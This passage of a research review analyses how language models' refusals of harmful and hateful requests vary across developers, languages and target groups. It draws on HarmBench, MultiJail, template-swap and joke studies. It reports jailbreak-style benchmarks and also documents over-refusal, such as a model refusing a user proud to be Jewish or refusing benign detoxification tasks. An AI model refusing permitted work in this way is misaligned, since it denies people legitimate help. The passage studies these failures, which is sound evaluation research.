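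One explanation is that the single score mixed several traits. If OpenAI and Anthropic models differ in how they handle copyright, for instance, matching on the total will pair models that are not equally cautious about other requests. But Stewart and colleagues warn that narrower matching can also hide real differences between developers. Suppose developer A trains its models to be strict about cybercrime, and its typical model refuses 80 of 100 cybercrime prompts and 60 of 100 harassment prompts. Developer B has the opposite priorities, and its typical model refuses 60 cybercrime prompts and 80 harassment prompts. Both models refuse 140 prompts in total, so matching on the total pairs them, and the odds of refusing a typical cybercrime prompt are 2.7 times as high for A's model. If the researcher matches on the cybercrime score instead, A's typical model is paired with an unusually strict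 model from B that also refuses 80 cybercrime prompts. The DIF disappears, although A still trains its models to be stricter about cybercrime.

The strict cut-off also makes the change look more complete than it was, because many of the smaller differences between the developers remained. With a looser cut-off of 5 per cent per prompt, about 20 of the 398 prompts would be expected to exceed it by chance. With the single score, 94 did, and with matching within the three types, 50 still did.

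In tests of target groups, this is another reason to match models on harmful requests that mention no group. But a broad score has the opposite weakness, since it might produce DIF that comes more from memorized song lyrics than from any group. The matching requests should therefore have the same form as the prompts under test, with direct requests matched to direct requests. Reporting results under both a broader and a narrower score would also help, because a finding that appears under only one depends on an assumption about the trait.

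The HarmBench data also contain a large gap between two groups of models without detectable DIF. Models available only through their developers' services passed 77.6 per cent of the prompts on average, compared with 50.7 per cent for models with downloadable weights. The first group was more cautious overall, but no single prompt stood out from that difference enough to exceed the strict cut-off under any of the matching scores.

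### Jailbreak prompts in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues viewed the trait differently. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts that try to obtain harmful content, each translated into nine other languages. They collected ten responses to each version of each prompt from each of 61 configurations of 16 models, for a total of about 1.9 million. GPT-5.2 graded the responses on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two grades as safe.

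To check whether refusal is a single trait, the researchers ran a factor analysis, which identifies a few dimensions that explain why some responses rise and fall together across models. Each dimension has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it explains. On MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the minimum of 3 that the researchers had set for using a single scale. On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, and they describe the case for one dimension there as borderline.

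Random variation in the responses may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks, because Zhang and colleagues had ten responses per prompt for MultiJail and only one for XSafety. When they simulated models with only one trait, the main dimension captured 73 per cent of the variation with ten responses per prompt, but 24 per cent with one.

Other results from MultiJail fit a single trait less well. If one trait fully explained the results, and every prompt separated models high and low in that trait equally well, the 18 categories of harm would fall in roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. The orders agreed only moderately, at 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank of hate speech varied more than that of most categories, spanning eight ranks across the middle half of the configurations.

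Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism rather than a separate circuit for each topic. This goes further than their factor analysis can support, because it describes how models differ, not how any one of them works. If every developer trained ten separate safeguards, and developers who cared more about safety trained all ten more thoroughly, the models would differ along a single dimension even though each contained ten mechanisms. The researchers also cite evidence that a single direction in models' internal activity controls refusal. That is better evidence for a shared mechanism, but many separate triggers could still activate it, including the names of particular groups.

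A single dominant dimension can leave much of the variation between languages unexplained. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses more often in English than in any other language, although many researchers expected models to be least safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, and some models were. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0 per cent of the English prompts and 12.3 per cent of the Bengali ones. Poor comprehension does not explain this difference, since correcting for responses in which Grok had failed to understand the language changed its rates by less than one percentage point.

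In the equation from the previous section, these differences belong to $\delta$, which measures how far a model's caution on one group departs from its general caution. So $\delta$ can vary considerably between models even when the data pass a standard test for a single trait. If the same happened with target groups, one developer's models might protect a minority especially well and another's especially badly, and a factor analysis could still find one dominant dimension. The pattern may also depend on the benchmark. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but this set no longer included eight Grok configurations and now included eight GPT configurations.

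### Why the studies disagree about dimensions

The two teams disagree less than it appears, because they used different tests. Stewart and colleagues checked whether extra dimensions improved prediction, which even a modest second dimension can do. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the first dimension was much larger than the second. If HarmBench had equal numbers of standard and contextual prompts and no random noise, two traits with a correlation of 0.785 would have eigenvalues in the ratio 1.785 to 0.215, or about 8.3 to 1, which is higher than the ratio for MultiJail. Adding copyright as a third trait, with the correlations that Stewart and colleagues estimated, would lower the ratio to about 4. Both sets of prompts would therefore pass Zhang and colleagues' test, although the set with copyright contains three distinguishable traits.

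The prompts also differ. MultiJail consists of harmful questions and has no separate section on copyright, so it lacks one likely source of extra dimensions. The choice of models may matter as much. Stewart and colleagues studied older and newer models from many developers, including small open ones, while Zhang and colleagues studied 16 closed models from five families. Most of the configurations in the second study gave unsafe responses less than 12 per cent of the time, but the worst Grok configuration reached 28 per cent. A dimension that mainly separates some Grok models from the rest could be mistaken for general caution.

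The two studies also scored responses differently. Stewart and colleagues passed a response only if two AI judges both gave it full marks, whereas Zhang and colleagues also accepted partial refusals that offered only general information. Under the stricter rule, a model that declines politely and adds some background may fail prompts that a blunter model passes, so the score partly measures the style of refusal.

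In a larger study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on each of eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Their statistical criteria gave conflicting results on the third factor, so they consider only the existence of at least two factors robust.

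The strictness factor matters most for judging whether models learn a general rule. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse these harmless ones more often. Some of what looks like general caution is probably a general readiness to refuse, which could lead a model to refuse harmful requests about every target group without any accurate concept of harm.

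The other two factors are harder to interpret. The contextual-harm factor is based on AdvBench and a benchmark of health questions, but its name does not fit well because AdvBench consists mostly of blunt requests with no context. The researchers scored only these two of the eight benchmarks by searching responses for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The truthfulness factor combines a test of common misconceptions with the risky questions of Do-Not-Answer, and the researchers scored neither with a general-purpose AI judge. Such artefacts could easily affect studies of target groups, for example if different judges scored the responses to one team's prompts about religion and another team's prompts about disability.

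Studies can also find one dimension because they assume it. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a single safety trait to the responses of 77 models on all 400 HarmBench prompts. The fit reproduced the models' ranking almost perfectly, and its predicted pass rate for each prompt was close to the actual rate. But the software adjusts a separate difficulty for each prompt to match that prompt's pass rate, so accurate pass rates are weak evidence of a single trait. The researchers wanted to rank models more efficiently, and one dimension may be adequate for that.

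Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from an American research institute, gives some support to both sides. It found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, in the results of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks. HarmBench's standard and contextual prompts followed the safety dimension closely, while its copyright prompts did so much less. This suggests that most of HarmBench measures something in common, though Ai2 notes that another mix of benchmarks could produce other dimensions. BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety, so matching models on their refusals would be a poor way to prepare for comparing their BBQ answers.

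| Study | Models | Prompts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | HarmBench | More than one dimension, with copyright the most distinct |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | MultiJail and XSafety | One dominant dimension, borderline on XSafety |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight safety benchmarks | At least two dimensions, probably three |
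| Spagliardi and colleagues | 77 | HarmBench | One dimension, by assumption |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 benchmarks of safety and reasoning | One safety and one reasoning dimension |

These results don't show whether models follow a general rule or have group-specific safeguards. A single dimension would justify matching models on one score. A general rule would tend to produce a single dimension, but group-specific safeguards would also produce one if all developers covered the same groups and differed only in how strictly they trained their models. Separate dimensions for copyright or disguised requests would not be evidence against a general rule about hatred, since a model can apply such a rule consistently and still miss an insult hidden in a long story.

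Finding separate dimensions for target groups would be much more informative. To look for them, researchers could fit a statistical model with separate traits for caution about ethnicity, religion, disability and so on, and estimate the correlations between those traits. The correlations between HarmBench's subject areas, excluding copyright, were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85. Requests to mock two religions have far more in common than requests about weapons and misinformation, so a general rule should produce correlations at least that high. If they were clearly lower, it would be hard to argue that the models apply one concept of harm and differ only in how strictly they apply it.

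### Choosing a reference group

DIF results also depend on the reference group. Zhang and colleagues used English as the reference and looked for anchors that work alike in all ten languages. Purification left none, because a prompt without DIF in Korean might show it in Thai. They therefore discarded prompts that nearly always or almost never got safe responses, then chose the 40 that differed least, on average, between English and the translations. These anchors were only relatively stable. In a separate logistic regression check, they showed non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine non-English languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

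For the remaining prompts, they used a horseshoe prior on $\tau$, the departure of one prompt in one language. This prior pulls most values close to zero but lets a few stay large if the data strongly support them. It suits mistranslations because they affect only a few prompts. In the Bengali version, a request to hot-wire a car was mistranslated as a question about warming one up, which produced one of the largest values of $\tau$ in the study.

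With a horseshoe prior, most of the effect of a group-specific safeguard would probably appear in $\gamma$, the average for the group. Researchers who looked only at $\tau$ might then report that the model treats the groups alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on English by refitting their model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. They compared the lists of the 100 highest values of $\tau$ using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of entries two lists share by the number of distinct entries across both. The mean was 0.38, so two lists typically shared about 55 of their 100 entries. The researchers stress that this is 21 times the overlap expected by chance, but it is still low for identifying particular faulty prompts. Some of the change is unavoidable, because when Swahili becomes the reference, its own prompts have a $\tau$ of zero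 and drop off the list.

The broader findings were more stable. Rankings of models by general caution correlated at 0.88 on average between references, and English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. Theft, fraud and weapons stayed near the top of the list of problem categories.

The same thing would happen with social groups. Suppose that models readily refuse a certain insult about Muslims, but that the insult is one unit harder to refuse when it is about the French, the Roma or Belgians. With Muslims as the reference, the template has three high values of $\tau$. With the French as the reference, it has one low value, for Muslims, and would not appear in a list of the highest values. The responses are the same in both cases, but three groups seem to lack protection in the first, while one group seems to have extra protection in the second.

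Without a prior, the researcher could convert one description into the other by subtraction. A horseshoe prior prevents this because it shrinks departures from the reference, and those departures depend on which reference is chosen. It also favours descriptions with few exceptions. A neglected group would therefore be the better reference if tuning covered only a few groups, since the covered groups would be the exceptions, while a covered group would be better if tuning covered most groups. Researchers seldom know whether a commercial model's tuning covered few groups or most.

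No baseline is neutral either. Even a version of the prompt that mocks "people" in general differs from the versions under test, because it is not hatred of a social group and is probably less harmful. It seems better to measure each group against the average of all groups, or to report the difference between every pair, which for 16 groups means 120 comparisons. Refitting the analysis with each group as the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did with languages, would show which conclusions hold whichever group is used. Their results suggest that averages over many prompts are much more likely to hold than a list of individual prompts.

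A count of prompts with DIF needs its own baseline. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on translated mathematics problems and exam questions. On average, 48.3 per cent of the mathematics items and 31.8 per cent of the exam items showed significant DIF relative to English. These shares probably also depend on the reference language. Under the Rasch model, the difficulties of the mathematics problems correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu, so using Telugu as the reference would probably have changed the French results considerably.

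If translation alone can produce DIF in almost half of a set of arithmetic problems, finding it in a third of prompts about social groups would not by itself be evidence of group-specific safeguards. Researchers could estimate a baseline by changing something that should not matter, such as the phrasing of a request, and counting the prompts that show DIF.

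## Refusals when only the group in the request changes

The most direct way to compare target groups is to send a model the same hateful request many times, changing only the group it names. Khorramrouz and Levy did this with 800 request templates and 41 groups, for a total of 32,800 prompts. The groups were five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities (three from each of seven regions of the world).

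The templates came from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of prompts for testing moderation tools. The researchers looked for short, generic requests because longer ones often contain details that fit only one group. One template asks for a news report insinuating that the group is to blame for global conflicts, and others ask for mocking jokes or for insults to use in an argument. The researchers sent every prompt once to each of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sent the prompts to Gemini again with Google's separate safety filter set to block content that was very likely to be unsafe. All three models date from 2024, though Khorramrouz and Levy presented the study at a conference in July 2026.

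A list of stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" was used to identify about 72 per cent of the responses as refusals. Each model then sorted its own remaining responses into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. To check this procedure, two graduate students labelled 500 responses. Measured against their labels, its F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) was 98 per cent for refusals, but only 52 to 58 per cent for compliance and partial refusal. The students agreed with each other on only about half of the partial refusals. The refusal rates are therefore reliable, unlike the split between compliance and partial refusal.

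The rankings were as follows:

| Category | Refused most | Refused least | Where the models differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims, in every model | Taoists, in every model, usually followed by atheists and Christians | Little |
| Nationality | Mexicans, in the top three in every model | Americans, Canadians and the French | GPT-4o also ranked Chinese people and Iranians high, Llama ranked Ethiopians and Congolese high, and Gemini ranked Ethiopians, Turks and Indians high |
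| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women | GPT-4o showed no significant difference |
| Sexual orientation | A different group in each model | Heterosexuals, in every model | The most protected group |

Chance is a poor explanation for the religious ranking. If three models ranked ten religions at random, they would agree on the top two about once in 2,000 tries. The result for Mexicans is weaker on its own, because if the models ranked 21 nationalities at random, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of at least one nationality landing in the top three of all three models.

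Agreement between models, however, fits either hypothesis, because it is part of $\gamma$, the target effect that all models share. Disagreements are more informative, because if harm alone explained the nationality ranking, we would not expect GPT-4o to be especially protective of Iranians and Llama of the Congolese. But the researchers ran each prompt only once, and nationalities ranked next to each other in a list of 21 can easily swap places between runs.

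### How often the group made a difference

For most of the hateful requests, GPT-4o refused whatever group they named. The study's appendix counts the prompts from templates that a model refused for every group in a category. Dividing by the number of groups gives the number of templates, out of 800:

| Category | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini, filter off | Gemini, filter on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
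| Gender (5 groups) | 644 | 301 | 494 | 515 |
| Sexual orientation (5 groups) | 407 | 455 | 643 | 597 |
| Religion (11 terms) | 510 | 328 | 543 | 449 |
| Nationality (21 groups) | 430 | 292 | 446 | 303 |

Religion has 11 terms instead of 10, apparently because the researchers tested both "Jews" and "Jewish people". Counts for religion and nationality are lower partly because a single exception among many groups excludes a template.

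Gender and sexual orientation have five groups each, so their counts are comparable. GPT-4o refused far more templates for all five genders than for all five orientations, while Llama and Gemini did the reverse. Differences in the models' general caution cannot explain this reversal, and neither can the severity of the prompts, since every model received the same ones. A template is counted only if the model refuses it even for the least protected group, so GPT-4o evidently extends its protection to ordinary men and women much more fully than Llama does, but not to heterosexuals. This departure by particular models on particular targets is the $\delta$ in the earlier equation, and it is some of the best evidence in the study for group-specific safeguards. A defender of the general rule could reply that developers define harm differently, and that OpenAI's definition covers sexism against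 men.

The chi-square tests found significant differences in 15 of the 16 combinations of category and model setting. With thousands of prompts, even a small difference can be significant, so the size of the effect matters more. Cramér's V measures that size by rescaling chi-square to a range from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.33 for gender in Llama and a modest 0.10 to 0.28 in the other significant cases. Turning on Gemini's filter raised V in all four categories, for example from 0.13 to 0.20 for religion, but barely changed the overall mix of responses. Some unevenness in a commercial product may therefore come from a filter outside the model and not from safety tuning.

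The exception was gender in GPT-4o, with a chi-square of 10.87 and a p-value of 0.209. (The main text gives a p-value of 0.087, which does not match the statistic but is not significant either.) This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems, because the chi-square test ignores the fact that the same templates were used for every gender. GPT-4o refused at least 644 templates for every gender, so no more than 156 can contain any difference. If it refused 40 of those 156 only when they named transgender women and 22 only when they named men, an ordinary chi-square test would give 2.25, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance. McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing, would give 5.23, which is significant. For the other 15 combinations, accounting for the pairing would probably strengthen the result.

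Refusals also differed in length by group. Khorramrouz and Levy tested this on only the templates that a model had refused for every group in the category, and compared the groups within each template with Friedman's test. The differences were significant in every case except sexual orientation in Llama, so GPT-4o treats genders differently even where it refuses them equally often. On average, the models wrote longer refusals for men than for other genders. GPT-4o's refusals averaged 111 tokens (word-pieces) for gender, compared with 28 for religion and 20 for nationality. Llama's averaged 13 to 16 in all three categories, and Gemini's 105 to 123. A longer refusal might contain an explanation, an alternative or a lecture, and length alone doesn't show which.

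The researchers also combined identities into 24 intersectional groups, such as Mexican men, and tested GPT-4o and Llama on half of the templates. When one identity had a high refusal rate and the other a low one, the rate for the combination differed significantly from the lower rate but not from the higher one. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised refusals greatly. A safeguard tied to a group's name would produce this increase, since the name is still in the prompt. A general rule would too, because an insult to American transgender women is also an insult to transgender women. However, the rate for Mexican men fell between the rates for Mexicans and for men. If the word "Mexican" were enough to trigger a refusal, adding "men" should not have lowered the rate.

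### Jokes with the speaker and target reversed

A newer test broadly confirms these rankings with different requests and some later models. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked for jokes told by a member of one group about a member of another, then swapped the two. They used 33 identities and 80 templates. Half of the templates were openly malicious, asking for jokes that mock or attack the target, and half asked for lighthearted or harmless jokes. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the request in the direction stated than in reverse:

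| Request | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wealthy speaker, poor target | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied speaker, physically disabled target | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White speaker, Black target | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight speaker, gay target | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
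| Male speaker, female target | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist speaker, Jewish target | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

These pairs have the largest gaps in their categories, so typical gaps are smaller. Reversing a joke changes the speaker as well as the target, and models may refuse some speakers more often. To measure this, Kim and colleagues sent the same requests without specifying a speaker. Saying that the speaker was straight raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexuals by 20 points. Saying that the speaker was blind or a janitor lowered refusals by about 15 points on average. Two effects of this size in opposite directions would account for less than 40 points, so the largest gaps probably also reflect the target.

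GPT-4o's refusal rates for jokes about women and jokes about men differed by 25 points, whereas in the earlier study it refused requests about equally across genders. The speaker may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that GPT-4o refused most of the earlier study's requests for every gender, which left less room for its refusal rates to differ than there was with jokes.

Grok 4's gaps were small except for race. If severity alone drove the gaps, Grok should have had its largest ones for wealth and disability, as most of the other models did. But its gaps may be small simply because it refused few requests.

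Half of these requests were meant to be harmless, and some of the gaps are too large to come from the malicious half alone. Claude's 67.5-point gap for wealth corresponds to 54 of the 80 templates. Only 40 were malicious, so Claude must have refused at least 14 more of the 40 benign requests when a wealthy speaker joked about a poor person than in the reverse case. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek refused at least 11 more benign requests for jokes by able-bodied speakers about disabled people. Some of these requests may have become less benign when the identities were filled in. For example, a template asking for a harmless remark about someone's spending habits can seem less harmless when the speaker is rich and the target is poor.

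### Requests to make hateful text polite

If a model's over-refusal is concentrated on the groups it protects best, it may be reacting to their names. In content moderation, for example, a user can ask a model to detoxify a hateful comment, meaning to rewrite it without the abuse. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify about 47,000 toxic English texts from three data sets while preserving their meaning. Another model, Phi-4, checked the outputs for refusals, including unwanted moral advice. Its labels matched the human consensus on 87 per cent of a sample of 200 outputs.

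Refusal rates ranged from 2.7 per cent, for Qwen3 30B on the Davidson data set, to 32.5 per cent, for Mixtral on HateXplain. HateXplain had the highest rates overall, and the researchers suggest this is because it contains many more names of social groups. Only about 20 per cent of the refused HateXplain texts contained swear words, compared with about half of those from Davidson, so profanity was not the main trigger.

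To compare categories of target, Im and colleagues calculated a ratio:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of category } c \text{ among refused texts}}{\text{share of category } c \text{ among all texts}}$$

A ratio of 1.5 means that models refused texts in that category roughly one and a half times as often as the average text. The comparison is approximate because one text can belong to several categories. The average ratios across the nine models included 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, 0.99 for ability and 0.81 for gender and sex. The ratios for nationality and religion were consistently high across models, but the ratio for sexual orientation ranged from 0.70 for Mixtral to 1.43 for GPT-4o mini.

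The ratios do not adjust for toxicity, although the refused texts were more toxic than average for nearly every model. If insults to nationalities and religions are more toxic than sexist ones, their ratios would be higher even if models applied the same rule to every group. The categories are also too broad to show whether models over-refuse more for the groups they protect better. "Nationality", for example, combines Mexicans, whom models protect well, with the French, whom they protect poorly.

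Some of these refusals may be justified. A polite version of a comment that calls a nationality vermin is still bigoted if it preserves the meaning, and perhaps more persuasive. But removing a sexist swear word from a comment about the weather leaves a harmless sentence. A model that distinguished these cases would refuse more often for categories whose texts make hateful claims.

A translation experiment gives better evidence that the models react to wording. GPT-4o mini refused to detoxify 11.78 per cent of the HateXplain texts in English, but only 1.09 per cent when the researchers first translated the texts into Chinese and then translated the results back. A rule that depended only on meaning should have given similar results in both languages. But translation may soften an insult, and the model may be worse at recognizing hatred in Chinese. The researchers interpreted the low Chinese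 rates as a sign of reduced sensitivity.

### Adjusting for how toxic the prompts are

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* tried to correct for one of these problems. This audit, from May 2026, covers 21 models with downloadable weights and uses ToxiGen, a data set of about 251,000 machine-generated statements about 13 groups. Half of the statements are toxic and half are benign. Since some groups appear in more of the toxic prompts than others, the audit calculates an adjusted rate, which gives each group the same mix of toxic and benign prompts:

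$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refuse} \mid g) = \sum_t P(\text{refuse} \mid g, t)\, P(t)$$

Here $g$ is the group, $t$ is the prompt type (toxic or benign), and $P(t)$ is the share of prompts of type $t$ in the whole data set. The "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap" is the observed rate minus the adjusted rate. The largest gap reported in the audit is 2.16 percentage points, for the European model Teuken, although no gap in its detailed table exceeds 1.16.

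This gap is a group's observed refusal rate minus its own adjusted rate, so despite its name it does not compare one group with another. Suppose a model refuses 20 per cent of toxic prompts and 10 per cent of benign ones, whatever the group. If 60 per cent of the prompts about Latinos are toxic, its observed refusal rate for Latinos is 16 per cent and its adjusted rate is 15 per cent. The gap is one point, although the model treats every group identically. Two groups with an average mix of prompts would both have a gap of zero, even if the model refused prompts about one of them five times as often. Positive gaps, which the table describes as over-protection, mostly reflect the mix of prompts. For Latinos, the gap is positive or practically zero in every model, as it should be if it comes from the data.

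The small gaps show that the mix of toxic and benign prompts distorts ToxiGen's raw refusal rates very little. Models may still treat groups differently, and toxic prompts about some groups may be more severe than those about others.

### Whether over-refusal follows protection

Refusal rates on benign prompts are more relevant to the two hypotheses. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61 per cent of ToxiGen's benign prompts overall, but 16.32 per cent of those about Jews and 11.52 per cent of those about Latinos, the two highest rates for any group. The closely related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. Two independent AI judges gave almost identical over-refusal rates, with a correlation of 0.990 across models and benchmarks.

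Khorramrouz and Levy found that Llama 3.1 70B refused hateful requests about Jews more often than those about most other religious groups. Jews therefore rank near the top on both measures, as we would expect if safeguards were group-specific, but the two results come from different prompts and models of different sizes.

Within a single model the pattern is less clear. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also measured how often each model produced harmful content in response to toxic prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate for prompts about Jews, the group with the most over-refusal, was 0.19 per cent, the second highest of the 13 groups. The rate was lowest for prompts about Muslims, at 0.04 per cent, although they were not among the two groups with the most over-refusal.

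This difference also deserves little weight, because with nearly 10,000 toxic prompts per group, those rates amount to roughly 19 harmful responses about Jews and 4 about Muslims. The choice of judge matters far more, since one judge put the model's overall rate at 0.11 per cent and the other at 1.12 per cent. The audit's figures by group don't support its general conclusion that models protect people with disabilities less well than other groups. Airavata, an Indian model, produced harmful content most often about people with mental disabilities, at 8.99 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 7B produced it least often about the same group.

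The benign prompts also differed between groups in more than the group's name. A harmless statement about Jews may mention the Holocaust or antisemitism, and a model might refuse it because of those subjects. Only templates with interchangeable group names can rule this out. The benign jokes of Kim and colleagues come closest to such templates. They show that identity affects refusals of supposedly harmless requests, but the speaker changed as well.

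Tests with images rank the groups differently. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models about people in pictures, so that the group was visible but not named. Four models refused at most 2.2 per cent of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL refused most often for Asian people (50.8 per cent) and least often for Black people (35.4 per cent). Phi-3.5-Vision also refused most often for Asian people (64.7 per cent), but least often for Middle Eastern people (49.1 per cent). In both models, the odds of refusal were about 1.9 times as high for the most refused group as for the least refused. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) had GPT alter pictures of people to match an identity. GPT refused more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones, and more often for "gay" than for "straight". Black people do not rank near the top in these tests, which suggests that over-refusal does not simply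 follow salience. GPT also sometimes refused a request that it accepted on another occasion, so a difference between two single responses is weak evidence that it treats groups differently.

### What a general rule would do when it is unsure

Over-refusal concentrated on well-protected groups would not always be evidence against a general rule. Suppose a model can't tell whether a request is hostile, and estimates the probability at $p$. Answering a hostile request does harm $H$, and refusing an innocent one has a cost $C$. A model that minimizes expected harm should refuse when

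$$p > \frac{C}{H + C}$$

If answering a hostile request does as much harm as refusing a benign one, a model should refuse when the probability of hostility is above 50 per cent. If answering the hostile request does four times as much harm, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. If hatred does more damage to a persecuted group, the same rule will produce both more correct refusals and more false alarms for that group. A model can therefore over-refuse ambiguous requests, such as a request for jokes about a religion, while applying one concept of harm to everyone.

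When a request is plainly innocent, $p$ is close to zero and the rule recommends answering whatever the group, so it doesn't easily explain why a model refused the user who was proud to be Jewish. A good test would therefore use plainly innocent templates, such as requests for a recipe or a short history, and swap in every group for which there are also refusal rates on hateful requests. If the groups with higher refusal rates on hateful requests also had higher rates on innocent ones, that would be strong evidence that group names trigger refusals. None of these studies made that comparison with the same templates and models.

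### When swapping the name changes the request

Templates for hateful requests have the opposite weakness, because the request may not be equally hateful for every group. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls such cases asymmetric counterfactuals and gives the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only "gay" is a common insult, so a toxicity filter should not give both sentences the same score, and forcing it to could harm the more vulnerable group.

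In Khorramrouz and Levy's data, the template about global conflicts produces requests that differ in severity depending on the group named. A report that blames Jews for the world's wars repeats a conspiracy theory that has been used to justify murder. A report that blames Taoists would be strange, but few readers would believe it and nobody would be likely to act on it. Without severity ratings, nobody can tell how much of the gap in refusals between Jews and Taoists comes from templates like this one.

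*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) suggests an automatic check. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate the probability of a sentence before and after the swap, and keeps the new version only if it is at least as probable as the original. This would probably remove the report about Taoists. It would also remove many ordinary sentences about Taoists because their name is rare, and safety tuning may have missed the groups that are rarely mentioned. Comparing the probability of the rest of the sentence, given the name, would reduce this problem. Even then, probability measures how familiar an accusation is, and an unfamiliar accusation can be just as harmful. Human ratings of severity would be more expensive but much easier to interpret.

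### Whether equal treatment is the right standard

Even with perfect severity ratings, people would disagree about what a model ought to do. Khorramrouz and Levy conclude that guardrails should judge a request by its content and intent rather than by demographic labels. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response sometimes depends on the group. For example, American law requires men but not women to register for a draft, and assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than assuming the same of an atheist, because it reinforces an existing stereotype. Wang, Phan and colleagues also found that a model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks, so those benchmarks reward models for overlooking differences that matter.

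The researchers wrote eight benchmarks of their own, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer depends on the group and 1,000 where it does not. One asks which of two stereotyped assumptions would be more harmful. They score models on two measures:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

$A$ is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups. $B$ and $C$ are the numbers of questions on which it should have done so but chose the wrong group or no group. $D$ and $E$ are the numbers on which it favoured one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on DiffAware, while one that distinguishes between them whenever it can may do well on DiffAware but will have a lower CtxtAware score.

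GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the newer ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their DiffAware scores, even on factual questions. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. These results suggest that an audit that penalizes every difference in refusal rates could push developers towards models that no longer account for why some insults are worse than others.

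The fact that one insult is milder than another is no reason for a model to write it. Wang and colleagues accept that one might want to remove all such stereotypes from an online space. They argue that relative harm still matters because moderators mostly decide how far to escalate a case and how much human oversight it needs, not just whether to remove a post. Requests for abuse are simpler to handle, since a model can refuse every version with little loss. Kim and colleagues, who also cite the case for difference awareness, likewise say that a model should refuse malicious requests in both directions, including a request by a gay speaker to attack straight people, even though they accept that the same joke can mean different things depending on who tells it to whom.

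This reply is convincing for serious abuse but less so for mild teasing, where some requests fall near the line between acceptable and harmful. A joke about French waiters being rude may be acceptable when the same joke about a persecuted minority is not, and a model that refused both would be needlessly strict. So unequal refusal of borderline jokes is weak evidence of a fault. Unequal refusal is much harder to excuse when the request is for an essay on why a nationality should be kept out of important jobs. The partial refusal that argued against giving Canadians such jobs in tech firms is a failure even if few Canadians would ever suffer from it.

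## Adversarial prompts about sixteen groups, and the effect of model size

Most of the hateful requests in those studies were blunt, but people who want abuse from a model often disguise their requests. A model may then protect only familiar targets. Brito and colleagues tested this with MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts about 16 groups. They sent every prompt to 14 models from 2024 and 2025, collecting 615,454 responses. They conclude that models have memorized safeguards for particular groups, and that larger models protect groups less equally than smaller ones.

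### How the researchers wrote and scored the prompts

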